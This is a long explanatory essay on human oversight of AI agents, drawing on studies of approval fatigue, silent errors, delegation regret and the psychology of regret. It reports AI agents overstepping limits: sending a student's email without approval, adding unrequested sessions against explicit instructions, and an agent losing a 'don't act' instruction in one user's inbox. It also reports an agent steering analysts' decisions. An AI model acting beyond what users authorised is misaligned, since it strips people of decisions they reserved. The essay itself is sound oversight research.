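Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more alert, but that a single success can undo this. They call the evidence suggestive because the 9% figure comes from only six people. It also covers only 11 cases, so one more catch would have raised it by nine percentage points. The tasks differed greatly in difficulty, but the contrast remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for this.

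The drop to 9% is also larger than fading alertness alone would explain. Participants caught roughly four in ten silent errors when no visible failure had yet occurred in that round, so if alertness had simply worn off, the catch rate should have returned to about that level. Either a success after a failure makes people less careful than they were to begin with, or chance exaggerated the fall. The experiment is too small to tell which. Across all task orders, people caught about the same share of silent errors before and after a visible failure.

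### What changes as people gain experience

The experiment lasted one session, but people who use an agent at work may do so hundreds of times. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could switch to full auto-approval.

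New users let the agent act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts the share at over 40% for people who had used the agent for roughly 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

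Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change of strategy. New users approve each action, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs correcting, and they may be better at judging when to do so. The company adds that some experienced users may just have changed a default they didn't like. The comparison may also reflect who kept using the product, since people who distrusted the agent were probably less likely to reach their 750th session.

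Later figures are consistent with a move away from approving each step, but they measure different things. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of those about how to do it. Users with more expertise in the task also let the agent do more per prompt, with about five actions for novices and 12 for experts.

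In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that 25% of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off, and that 62% of users had at some point used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Neither figure separates new users from experienced ones, so they don't extend the February comparison. On 14 August, the company changed the default for new sessions on several of its plans to a mode where an automated check reviews actions in place of the user. Since then, a session without prompts may only mean that the user accepted the default.

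### A lapse of attention or a sensible strategy?

Anthropic has attributed the drop in checking to a change of strategy and, a month later in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Both explanations can be true, since people who have stopped reading prompts lose little by switching them off. Oversight then depends on whether they watch for trouble and whether they can see it by watching.

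People have good reasons not to approve every step. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible. Checking everything can also make results worse. Bainbridge describes a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made all the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) treat live monitoring, steering and later auditing as distinct ways to oversee an agent, so someone who no longer approves each action may still be overseeing it.

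Some people also get better results while intervening less. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If an agent makes fewer mistakes, people should need to correct it less. In the June data, sessions with more expert users succeeded more often, even though those users let the agent do more at a time. But Claude judged both expertise and success by reading records of the sessions. Code with a silent error can pass its tests, and the user can be happy with it, so Claude could easily count such a session as a success.

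The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of active monitoring than it first appears. Someone who approves each action can refuse one at the prompt, but someone on full auto-approval has to interrupt, so interruptions would rise as people switched to auto-approval even if they objected no more often. Longer turns also leave more time to interrupt. If new users' turns contained five actions and experienced users' turns contained 12, like those of novices and experts in the June data, interruptions would have fallen from 1 per 100 actions among new users to 0.75 among experienced users. This is only an illustration, because someone can have used Claude Code for months and still be a novice at a particular task.

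People also interrupt for reasons other than mistakes. According to The Decoder, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some people stopped the agent because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, experience with agents didn't help people catch silent errors, but programming skill did. This counts against the idea that heavy users learn when to step in, although a study of 36 people could have missed a modest benefit. Some participants had good reason not to try very hard. One said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would check more if a task were serious. But people who sensibly decide to check less should be less sure of the result, and most participants who missed an error were confident that the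 code was right.

Fatigue better explains the results of a test reported by Anthropic, in which paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The commands didn't become less dangerous as the session went on. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the outcome.

Moving away from step-by-step approval is often sensible, but watching for trouble can replace it only where the trouble is visible. A traveller may well notice an agent stuck on a payment page, but nothing prompts them to look if the agent smoothly books the wrong weekend. Bainbridge advised designers that "automatic systems should fail obviously". When an agent's mistakes are not obvious, its user needs to check the finished work for the particular ways it could be wrong, even after a long run of successes.

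People also seem to oversee agents less on complex tasks. On Anthropic's public interface, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex. Anthropic offers two possible explanations. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and experienced users may bring the more complex tasks.

### When there is no error to find

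Some of an agent's choices are neither right nor wrong. People usually assume that experts who delegate their work still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* with 50 professional analysts, who used a coding agent to analyse data and then recommended whether to roll out or discontinue a policy.

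The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The analysts, who didn't know this, chose the agent's option 86% of the time. They would have chosen it 50% of the time if the agent had had no influence.

They had not necessarily been careless, since both options were reasonable and a good argument may have persuaded them. Most remembered their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. But when they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

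These analysts had made no mistake, so no test or warning could have alerted them. The result also complicates the finding that Claude Code's users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do, because a choice that the agent persuaded someone to make can look like the person's own in a record of the session.

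## Why do people object to an agent's action that turned out well?

The analysts in that experiment were content with choices an agent had steered them towards. Users can also be unhappy with an agent that competently does what they asked. The Virginia Tech students who used OpenClaw reacted this way to one of their five tasks. Pochampally and colleagues asked the 20 students seven questions after each task, and the table gives their average answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

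| | Find a tuition deadline | Email a professor | Compare internships | Plan two days | Check a submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent succeeded | 4.80 | 3.70 | 4.70 | 4.30 | 4.80 |
| Trust in the agent | 3.90 | 3.10 | 3.95 | 3.85 | 3.80 |
| Usefulness | 4.30 | 3.45 | 4.35 | 4.05 | 4.25 |
| Knew beforehand what it would do | 4.00 | 3.20 | 3.50 | 3.75 | 3.70 |
| It needed supervision | 2.05 | 2.60 | 2.10 | 2.15 | 2.35 |
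| Wanted to check the result | 3.45 | 3.80 | 3.65 | 3.15 | 3.35 |
| Wanted it to ask before acting | 2.85 | 4.65 | 2.50 | 2.55 | 2.40 |

Although the submission check had the highest stakes, students trusted the agent with it (3.80) about as much as with the low-stakes tasks, and it was the task where they least wanted the agent to ask first (2.40). For the email, a routine request for clarification, students trusted the agent less (3.10) and had a stronger preference for it to ask first (4.65). Both differences were statistically significant despite the small number of students.

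The students rated the email as needing only slightly more supervision than the other tasks, and they were only slightly keener to check the result. Neither rating varied reliably between tasks. So they apparently wanted the agent to stop once, just before it sent the email, and didn't want to watch it work.

The students' comments fit this reading. When they named the most confusing or risky aspect of the email task, all 20 mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One thought it might be risky to let the agent send an unchecked email but added that "it did a good job with the information provided".

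Another student had told the agent to send the email once it had written it. The student still thought "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions" before a person had reviewed the text, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". The student had given the instruction before the email existed, so had not yet approved what it said.

None of the 20 students ruled out using the agent afterwards. Eighteen considered it riskier than an ordinary chatbot, but 14 considered it more capable.

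### Delegation regret, trust violation and automation surprise

Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction "delegation regret", dissatisfaction that an agent acted without authorization even though it did the work well. They distinguish it from two older ideas in automation research. In a trust violation, the user relies on a system and its output turns out to be wrong. In an automation surprise, the system may have acted correctly, but the user doesn't understand what it did or why. Sarter and Woods described such surprises among pilots whose cockpit automation took correct but unexpected actions.

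The traveller with the cottage could have any of these complaints. If the agent books the wrong weekend, that is a trust violation, and a more accurate agent would prevent it. If the agent books the right weekend but the traveller can't tell why there are two charges on the card, that is an automation surprise, and a clearer record would help. If the agent books a suitable cottage and the traveller understands what happened but had expected to approve the payment, that is delegation regret. Better accuracy or a better explanation wouldn't remove this objection, because the traveller wanted a say before the money left the account.

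The name is slightly misleading, because regret usually involves thinking that a different choice would have turned out better. Here the outcome may be as good as the user could have hoped for, and the complaint is mostly about who made the final decision.

The categories overlap. Pochampally and colleagues also count the reaction to the unannounced schedule file as delegation regret. But one student complained that the agent "failed to mention" the file, and students' average rating for wanting the agent to ask first was only 2.55 on that task. Telling students about the file might have satisfied them, so their reaction looks more like an automation surprise. The email may have involved some surprise too, since it had the lowest rating for knowing beforehand what the agent would do, although differences on that question were not statistically significant. Software practitioners have similarly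 mixed concerns. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey, found that they care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it and whether they can work out afterwards what happened.

### How well does the student study support the claim?

None of the seven questions measured regret. Pochampally and colleagues inferred it from the comments, and asking for the most confusing or risky aspect of a task invites complaints. A student can think that sending an unchecked email was the riskiest step, or want the agent to ask next time, without regretting what happened. The two researchers who labelled the comments agreed on 91% of the labels, but the complaints they both recognised may not have been regret. Before they started, 15 of the 20 students had also named security and unintended actions as a concern.

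The quality of the email may explain part of the result. Its success rating of 3.70 was the lowest of the five, so some students may have wanted a preview because they disliked what the agent wrote. This could well have reduced their trust, but it is a weaker explanation for their wish to be consulted. That wish averaged 4.65, so at least 13 of the 20 students must have chosen the maximum, yet the researchers report that most students considered the text adequate or good. The schedule also had a lower success rating than the three remaining tasks, but students were no keener for the agent to ask about it. Students may also have marked the email down because the agent had sent it without asking.

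Even if students did object to the sending itself, the email task differed from the others in too many ways to tell which feature bothered them. All the students also did the tasks in the same order, with the email second, right after a simple file search, so some of the reaction may have been shock at seeing the agent do so much more.

No group of students saw a preview, which is the study's most serious gap for designers. Asked which safeguards they wanted, 15 of the 20 students chose better previews and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts. But the study can't show that either would have made them more satisfied, and someone who wants a prompt after one email may no longer want it after approving 50. Pochampally and colleagues expect the reaction to be stronger in real life, because the students knew the email was going to a test account. That seems likely for embarrassment, but the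 students also didn't have to live with the interruptions they asked for.

### Does it matter whether the user gave permission?

A better test would keep the quality of the work the same and change only whether the agent respected the user's wishes. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do et al., 2026) came close to this with 30 students and working professionals. Participants read records of an agent's behaviour over a simulated week, imagined being its user, and rated their trust in it on days 2, 4 and 7. The agent always did the work correctly, but in some records it acted without the approval the user had required, and in others it kept asking for approval when the user had told it to go ahead.

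In one record, the user of a language-learning app tells the agent to get confirmation before adding any review session or reminder. On day 2, the agent asks and the user agrees. On day 4, it adds a 15-minute session and a reminder without asking, then tells the user. The session doesn't clash with anything, and the user can delete it at any time.

When an agent that had followed the user's wishes stopped doing so, participants' trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale. One participant saw no major harm, but said "my trust declined because it handled things differently from what was requested". Trust recovered only partly when agents went back to following the user's wishes. In records where the agent lapsed once and then corrected itself, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the final action highly appropriate.

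Participants also disliked needless questions, so they didn't value being consulted for its own sake. One "stopped trusting" an agent that twice sought approval after the user had told it not to. In 88.3% of comparisons between agents that did equally good work, participants chose the one that followed the user's wishes, whether the user wanted to approve the action or leave it to the agent.

Oh and colleagues also made participants choose between complete work and respect for the user's wishes. When the user required approval, participants chose an agent that asked first but had left something out in 68.3% of cases, over one that did complete work without asking. When the user had fully delegated the task, they chose an agent that had done everything but asked unnecessarily in 85% of cases, over one that went ahead with incomplete work. The researchers conclude that people tolerate too much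 asking better than too much acting. A simpler reason may also be that the agent that asked had not yet acted, so the user could still correct its proposal.

These results are good evidence that an agent can lose trust by breaking an explicit instruction, even when its work is correct. They are weaker evidence about the Virginia Tech email, because those students hadn't told the agent to ask first, and at least one had told it to send. Oh and colleagues' participants were also judging on behalf of an invented user. Their own preferences about approval made little difference to their choices, so they may have been judging whether the agent obeyed more than imagining how they would feel.

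People object less to some actions that nobody requested. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer science students judged whether an agent should act, ask or refuse in 156 short scenarios. Some scenarios came in pairs that differed only in the user's request. In one pair, the agent proposes moving a meeting to 3 PM. The user asked for the move in one version, and only for a report on calendar conflicts in the other. Across 12 such pairs, 80.6% of votes were for acting when the user had requested the action, compared with 52.8% when the user hadn't. Most of the judges still favoured acting in eight of the 12 unrequested cases.

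Going beyond a request is therefore not always enough to provoke an objection. But there were only three judges, and they were reading about other people's calendars. Their answers also don't explain what was special about the email. When Pochampally changed only whether other people would see the result, most judges favoured acting in every case. The scenarios were apparently too harmless to reveal any effect of visibility.

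### Trusting an AI without handing over control

If people object to an agent's action because they don't trust the agent, greater trust should make them more willing to give up control. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) found that greater trust had this effect, but only up to a point. They recruited 56 people with engineering backgrounds from a university in Milan. Each person watched seven short videos and inspected what appeared to be an AI's answer to a question about each one. For each video, they then rated their trust from 0 to 4 and chose how they would use the AI to summarise a similar video, giving 392 choices in total.

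| Trust rating | Refuse the AI's help | Use it and check the output | Delegate fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 88 | 84 | 3 |
| 3 | 26 | 109 | 18 |
| 4 | 0 | 37 | 27 |

Chiatti and colleagues counted trust ratings of 3 and 4 as high. In 172 of the 217 high-trust cases (79%), people still planned to check the output or refused the AI's help. The share was 88% at a rating of 3 and 58% at the maximum of 4, so the overall figure depends partly on the cutoff for high trust. When people trusted the AI one point more than they usually did, their odds of choosing a more hands-off option were about 15 times higher.

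No agent acted in this study, and promising to check a hypothetical summary takes no effort. People who plan to check a summary are also guarding against mistakes, whereas the students objected to an email that most of them considered adequate. So the 79% is evidence that people can trust an AI and still keep control, but not evidence of delegation regret.

People can also hand over most of a task while keeping one part of it. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents. Respondents were more willing to delegate communication and travel than health or professional matters, but many wrote that they wanted the agent to do much of the work while they kept the final decision. This is compatible with the students' reaction to the email, because someone can be glad to have an agent write an email and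 still want to send it themselves.

### What are people protecting?

People may object because they want final authority over the decision. They don't insist on it everywhere, since the Virginia Tech students had little desire for the agent to ask before searching files or planning a schedule. But when a user has explicitly reserved a decision, an agent that makes it anyway loses trust, even over something as trivial as a 15-minute review session.

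Another possible reason is concern for reputation. The email went to a professor in the student's name, and one student wrote that "it was scary to see it send out emails on my behalf". *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) offers some support for this explanation. People supervising a simulated agent mostly approved an unrequested call to an airport, but far fewer approved an unrequested public post about their travels. Both actions reach other people, but only the post makes information about the user public. Reputation can't explain the objection to a private calendar entry, though.

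People may also want the chance to change their minds. The student who had asked for the email to be sent gave this reason, and it would explain why students trusted the agent with the submission check, where they could still decide what to hand in. This seems the best explanation for the email, where reputation made a second look more valuable. Authority seems to matter more once the user has told the agent to ask.

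These motives call for different designs. Suppose an agent showed the student the finished email and sent it ten minutes later unless the student stopped it. A student who wanted to fix the wording or avoid embarrassment could do so in that time. But a student who believed that the decision to send was theirs could still object, because the agent would be treating silence as permission.

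## Does a bad outcome hurt less when someone else made the choice?

Someone who makes their own decision may have to live with having made it badly. People often avoid this risk by letting a friend, a doctor or a shop assistant decide. Whether a bad outcome is then easier to bear depends partly on which painful emotion we mean.

Regret is the painful thought that a different choice would have led to a better outcome. Disappointment is the reaction to an outcome that falls short of expectations, whatever the cause. Guilt is the feeling of having done wrong, usually by harming someone. Suppose a woman picks a seaside cottage for a family holiday and it rains all week. She is disappointed because she expected sun. She regrets her choice when she learns it was sunny at the mountain cottage she turned down. If her father had begged her to choose the mountains for his health, she may also feel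 guilty. Delegation regret is different because it concerns authorization and can arise even when the outcome is good.

### Regret as a comparison

In the standard economic theory of choice, people weigh the value of each possible outcome by its probability and pick the option with the highest total. Real choices often depart from this. Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, suggested that people care about more than the money they end up with. They may later discover that another option would have been better, and some will give up money to avoid that feeling. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a similar theory in the same year. In a simple form of it, the value of getting x when the other option would have given y is

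V = v(x) + R(v(x) − v(y))

where v is the value of an outcome considered alone, and R is the regret or rejoicing that comes from comparing the two. R is negative when the forgone outcome was better and zero when the two were equal.

Suppose a traveller can buy a train ticket today for $80 or wait until Friday, when the price has an 80% chance of being $50 and a 20% chance of being $180. For simplicity, let v be the negative of the price paid, and let R be −d²/100 when the ticket costs d dollars more than the alternative and zero when it costs less. The traveller buys today, and on Friday the price is $50. The ticket cost $30 more than the alternative, so R is −900/100 = −9 and V is −80 − 9 = −89. The traveller feels as bad as if they had paid $89 and had nothing to regret.

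Regret can also change the choice itself. Waiting would cost $76 on average and buying today costs $80, so someone who cared only about money would wait. But if the price rose to $180, the traveller who had waited would have paid $100 more than today's price, and V would be −180 − 100 = −280. The average value of waiting is 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × (−280) = −96, compared with 0.8 × (−89) + 0.2 × (−80) = −87.2 for buying today. A traveller who expects to feel regret would therefore buy today, paying $4 more on average to avoid the chance of a very large regret.

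Suppose the traveller's sister picked the $80 ticket and the traveller paid for it. The formula still gives −89, because the prices are unchanged and it has no term for who chose. But Loomes and Sugden defined v as the value an outcome would have for someone who had not chosen it, which implies that only choosers feel the extra regret. Psychologists later disagreed over whether this assumption was true.

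### Does regret require responsibility?

*Regret and Responsibility in the Evaluation of Decision Outcomes* (Connolly, Ordóñez and Coughlan, 1997) tested the assumption in five experiments. In the basic scenario, three students end up in section B, a reasonably good section of a course. Alan started in a better section, Bob was in B all along and Chuck came from a worse one. In one version the students decide whether to switch, and in the other a computer reassigns them. Participants rated how happy each student would be.

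They expected Chuck to be the happiest and Alan the least happy, but whether the student or the computer had decided made no significant difference in any experiment. Connolly and colleagues concluded that people react to how they reached an outcome, and that it matters little "whether one is the driver or the passenger".

Zeelenberg, van Dijk and Manstead (1998), in *Reconsidering the Relation between Regret and Responsibility*, objected that a rating of happiness doesn't measure regret. They repeated the basic design with 60 Dutch students and then with another 80, and asked about each emotion separately. The table gives the average ratings for Alan, who lost his place in the better section. Happiness runs from −5 to +5 and the other ratings from 1 to 9.

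| | Experiment 1: computer moved him | Experiment 1: he chose to move | Experiment 2: computer moved him | Experiment 2: he chose to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 2.50 | 6.50 | 1.80 | 7.10 |
| Happiness | −3.50 | −2.97 | −2.80 | −2.40 |
| Regret | 3.53 | 7.23 | 2.95 | 7.70 |
| Disappointment | 7.43 | 6.10 | 7.30 | 6.15 |

Participants thought Alan would be about equally unhappy whether he or the computer had chosen. They expected him to feel much more regret if he had chosen, and somewhat more disappointment if the computer had. This suggests that a bad outcome hurts about as much overall when someone else decides, but in a different way. Consistent with this, participants who expected Alan to be more disappointed also expected him to be less happy, but participants' ratings of his regret were unrelated to their ratings of his happiness.

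These results may only show how people use the word "regret". Zeelenberg and colleagues considered this and replied that regret and disappointment feel different and affect later decisions differently. But their participants were guessing at the feelings of a fictional student, so the experiments can't establish what a real student in that situation would feel.

The second experiment also raises doubts about Connolly and colleagues' emphasis on how people reach an outcome. This time each participant read about only one student, and whether he had started in a better section did not reliably affect any rating. The earlier effect may have depended on seeing the three students side by side.

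Ordóñez and Connolly replied in *Regret and responsibility* (2000), and Zeelenberg, van Dijk and Manstead answered them in *Regret and responsibility resolved?* (2000). Connolly and Zeelenberg, one researcher from each side, then proposed decision justification theory in *Regret in Decision Making* (2002). The theory divides regret into two parts, one that comes from comparing the outcome with a better one and another that comes from blaming oneself for a poor choice.

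Either part can occur alone. Someone who bought a ticket at a sensible price and then saw it get cheaper may wish they had waited without thinking they chose badly, and a person who drove home without insurance may think it was stupid even though nothing happened. The theory also explains why participants in the first Dutch experiment expected Alan to feel a little more regret (3.53) than Bob (2.70) or Chuck (2.10) even when the computer made all the assignments and none of the three had decided anything.

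If self-blame is a separate part of regret, having a good reason for a decision should reduce regret. People tend to regret a change that turns out badly more than a decision to leave things as they are. *Regret in Repeat Purchase versus Switching Decisions* (2002) studied shoppers who either switched products or bought the same one again, and found that they regretted a switch less if they could justify it. Alan's regret is harder to explain this way. In the version where he chose, he switched only after a lot of research and many conversations with other students, yet participants still expected him to feel strong regret. No version had him switch without this preparation, so it is unclear whether it reduced the regret they expected.

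On this theory, letting someone else choose can remove the self-blame but not the comparison. The traveller whose sister bought the $80 ticket still knows it cost $30 more than it needed to. Some self-blame may also remain if the traveller knew the sister never checks prices.

### When none of the options is attractive

The students in these scenarios had tolerable outcomes. *The Psychological Pleasure and Pain of Choosing* (Botti and Iyengar, 2004) compared people who chose from a set of attractive or unattractive options with people who had the choice made for them. Before choosing, people predicted that they would be happier with an outcome they had picked themselves. They were right when the options were attractive, but when the options were unattractive, the people who had not chosen were more satisfied.

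This result conflicts with the equal happiness ratings for Alan. One reason may be that participants had to predict his feelings, and Botti and Iyengar found that people are bad at predicting even their own reactions to choosing. They also found that the difference in satisfaction appeared before people had experienced the outcome. Some of the discomfort must therefore come from having to pick something unpleasant, rather than from learning later that it was a mistake.

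The effect also depends on how different the options are. Botti and McGill (2006), in *When Choosing Is Not Deciding*, found that choosing made people more satisfied with good outcomes and less satisfied with bad ones when the options were easy to tell apart. When the options were similar, people were equally satisfied whether or not they had chosen. Someone who picks between two nearly identical bad hotels has little influence on the result.

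### Parents who decided and parents who did not

In *Tragic Choices*, Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) examined a decision in which every option is terrible, using interviews with 19 parents whose babies had died after a decision to limit life support. Nine were in the United States, where the parents made the decision, and ten were in France, where the doctors made it. The researchers contacted the parents two to three months after the death.

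Many of the American parents blamed themselves. One mother, whom the researchers call Sharon, said "I felt I played a part in an execution." None of the French parents expressed guilt, and most described less distress. A French mother called Nora said she could not regret making the decision because she had not made it. But the American parents had also dealt with more frequent medical staff changes, the French doctors gave less information about alternatives, and trust in doctors may differ between the countries. The nineteen interviews therefore can't show how much the parents' guilt and distress depended on who made the decision.

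Botti and colleagues ran three experiments in which Cornell University students, mostly undergraduates, imagined being the parents of Julie, a premature baby on a ventilator after a brain haemorrhage. Julie would die if treatment stopped, and if it continued she had a 40% chance of dying and a 60% chance of surviving with severe disabilities.

In the first experiment, 177 students each read one of three versions. Some had to choose whether to stop treatment. Others read that the doctors had explained both options and then decided to stop. The rest read that the doctors had decided to stop, with no mention that treatment could continue. Of the students who chose, 71% stopped treatment. The researchers left out those who continued it, so that Julie died in every case they compared. The ratings run from 1 to 9.

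| | Chose to stop treatment | Doctors decided after explaining both options | Doctors decided without mentioning an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 7.35 | 6.61 | 7.53 |
| Confidence that the decision was best | 6.77 | 5.59 | 5.39 |
| Liked having, or not having, to decide | 1.60 | 6.54 | 5.77 |
| Would rather have been in the opposite position | 2.74 | 4.76 | 4.48 |

Students whose doctors explained both options and then decided for them felt bad, but somewhat less so than students who chose for themselves. The choosers were the most confident that the decision was right, so greater doubt can't explain why they felt worse. Leaving out the choosers who continued treatment could have biased the comparison, but Botti and colleagues report much the same results when they included everyone.

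They attribute the difference to perceived causality, the sense of having personally caused what happened. That doesn't account for the students in the last column, who also had no part in the decision yet felt as bad as the choosers. Having someone else decide seems to help only if people also know what the alternatives were. The French parents likewise wanted to know what was happening even though they had no say.

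The second experiment had 146 participants, and this time the doctors decided to continue treatment. Choosers again felt worse, averaging 6.97 compared with 6.25 for the group whose doctors decided. But 77 of the 111 choosers chose to stop treatment, so most of them were imagining a baby's certain death, while everyone in the other group imagined a baby who might live. The gap may reflect that difference as well as who decided.

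The third experiment had 145 participants. In some versions of the story, the doctors added that in their opinion the only thing to do was withdraw treatment. Botti and colleagues expected this to make choosers feel less like the cause of the death. Without the added opinion, choosers averaged 7.42 and nonchoosers 6.40. With it, the averages were 6.81 and 6.89, so the gap disappeared. The researchers take this as support for perceived causality as the explanation, but nearly half of the change came from nonchoosers feeling worse, which that explanation doesn't predict. The questionnaire also had no question about how far participants felt they had caused the death. All three experiments used the same story at the same university, so they aren't fully independent replications.

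The bottom two rows of the table show a conflict that also came up in the interviews. Choosers hated having to decide but had little wish to let the doctors do it, while nonchoosers were fairly content but more willing to switch roles. French parents were similarly torn. One mother preferred that the doctors decide but said they should not decide alone.

### Handing over a choice on purpose

The students in the no-choice versions had no say in who would decide, whereas delegating is itself a decision. It can also be a way to manage regret in advance. *A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0* (Zeelenberg and Pieters, 2007) covers both how people do this and how they deal with regret they already feel. Some people, for example, choose so that they will never find out what the other option would have brought. Steffel and Williams (2018), in *Delegating Decisions*, tested whether people hand over choices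 for a similar reason.

In the first study, 196 people imagined choosing between two ice cream flavours they liked about equally, and then not enjoying the one they got. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their own responsibility at 5.91 if they had chosen the flavour themselves and 4.52 if they had asked the server, Jenny, to choose. Jenny's rating rose from 1.69 to 3.27 when she chose. So people expected delegation to reduce their responsibility, but they still considered themselves more responsible than Jenny.

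If people delegate to avoid regret, they should do it more often when a choice is hard and they are more likely to get it wrong. Four experiments varied the difficulty in different ways.

| Choice | Easy version | Hard version | Delegated when easy | Delegated when hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earphones to keep (366 people) | Earbuds or over-the-head headphones | Silver or grey earbuds | 11% | 28% |
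| Jelly bean to taste (200 people) | 5 flavours | 25 flavours | 17% | 28% |
| Imagined neck surgery (296 people) | Options in plain language | Same options in medical jargon | 20% | 38% |
| Imagined new doctor (815 people) | One doctor better on both main points | Each doctor better on one | 29% | 44% |

The jelly bean result fell just short of statistical significance, but the other three differences were clear. Even so, most people made the hard choices themselves.

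Indifference could also explain some of these results. Someone offered silver or grey earbuds may not care which pair they get, so they lose nothing by letting the experimenter choose. The surgery experiment is harder to explain this way, because only the wording changed. People who read the jargon remembered fewer details, but the difference in delegation was at least as large among those who remembered everything (38% compared with 14%). The effort of choosing doesn't fully explain delegation either. In the experiment on choosing a doctor, people were no more likely to delegate when they could switch freely than when the choice was binding for a year.

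A later experiment by Steffel and Williams separated regret from disappointment. Both contributed to delegation, but only expected regret led to it directly. This makes sense, since a diner who asks the waiter to choose is less at fault for a bad meal, even though the food is no better. People who could delegate were also less likely to choose nothing when the choice was hard.

In the experiments in the table, Steffel and Williams measured who delegated a choice, but not whether delegating reduced regret after a bad outcome. People who delegate can still regret not deciding for themselves, a regret that parents couldn't have if their doctors never asked them to choose. Sharing responsibility does seem to reduce regret in at least one related situation. *Regret, blame, and division of responsibility in games* (Vravosinos, 2023) found that players regretted a poor move less when they could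 blame another player for not making a move that would have left both better off. But both players were acting, and neither had delegated a choice to the other.

### The lorry driver

So far, feeling worse has mostly meant wishing one had chosen differently or blaming oneself for a poor choice. In his 1976 essay *Moral Luck*, the philosopher Bernard Williams described a feeling that can arise without either. In his example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Everyone who sees the accident will regret it, but the driver will feel something that even a passenger in the cab will not, because he is the one who killed the child. Williams called this agent-regret, where the "agent" is the person who acted.

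The driver did nothing wrong and had no reason to drive differently, so guilt would be misplaced. Still, he may want to make amends, perhaps by visiting the family. Friends will rightly tell him it wasn't his fault, but Williams observed that people would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too easily and felt no worse than a bystander.

Decision justification theory doesn't easily explain this case. The driver and the passenger can both compare what happened with something far better, and neither made a poor choice. The theory's two parts are therefore the same for both, but the driver's distress is different. For many real drivers, agent-regret may be only self-blame that persists because they can never be quite sure they were blameless. That doesn't explain why people would think less of a driver who knew for certain that he was blameless and felt nothing in particular.

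On Williams's account, someone could feel agent-regret about having asked a delegate to do something that turned out badly. He limited agent-regret to a person's own past actions or, at most, actions in which they see themselves as a participant, but he extended it to almost anything a person causes by doing something intentionally. Suppose a shopkeeper asked the driver to make an extra delivery that afternoon, and the accident happened on that trip. Asking was the shopkeeper's own action, and without it the child would be alive. The shopkeeper could regret it in the way Williams describes, and might also want to visit the family.

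The connection is weaker if the driver was speeding to get home early, because the driver's own decision then came between the request and the death. It is also weaker for the owner of a haulage firm who sends out fifty lorries a day and doesn't know which roads they take. The owner caused the trip as surely as the shopkeeper did, but may find it harder to see themselves as a participant in the accident. Williams's test, whether people see themselves as participants, doesn't settle how much they need to have known or decided.

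The American parents are the closest thing to real evidence. Parents like Sharon authorised the end of treatment, but the hospital staff carried it out. Sharon still described it as something she had taken part in, and said it was right for her son although she felt against it. Her distress at having made a decision she thought right is close to the agent-regret Williams described. But she also said she should not have done it, which is ordinary self-blame, so hers is not a pure case. Nora lost her son after the same kind of decision and didn't see it as her own. If the two mothers are any guide, whether someone can feel agent-regret over a delegate's action depends more on having agreed to that particular action than on having carried it out.

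## What do people feel, and whom do they blame, when an AI agent does harm?

Sharon blamed herself for a decision she had agreed to, while Nora did not blame herself for a decision her doctors had made. People whose AI agents do damage are often in between, because they gave the agent its task and access but may never have agreed to the harmful action. The fullest accounts come from people who work in software. They know more than most users about how agents fail and have professional reputations to protect, so they may not feel or say what other people would.

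### The inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), she explains that this had worked well on a small "toy" inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the record of a long session so the model can keep working. The shortened record left out her instruction to wait.

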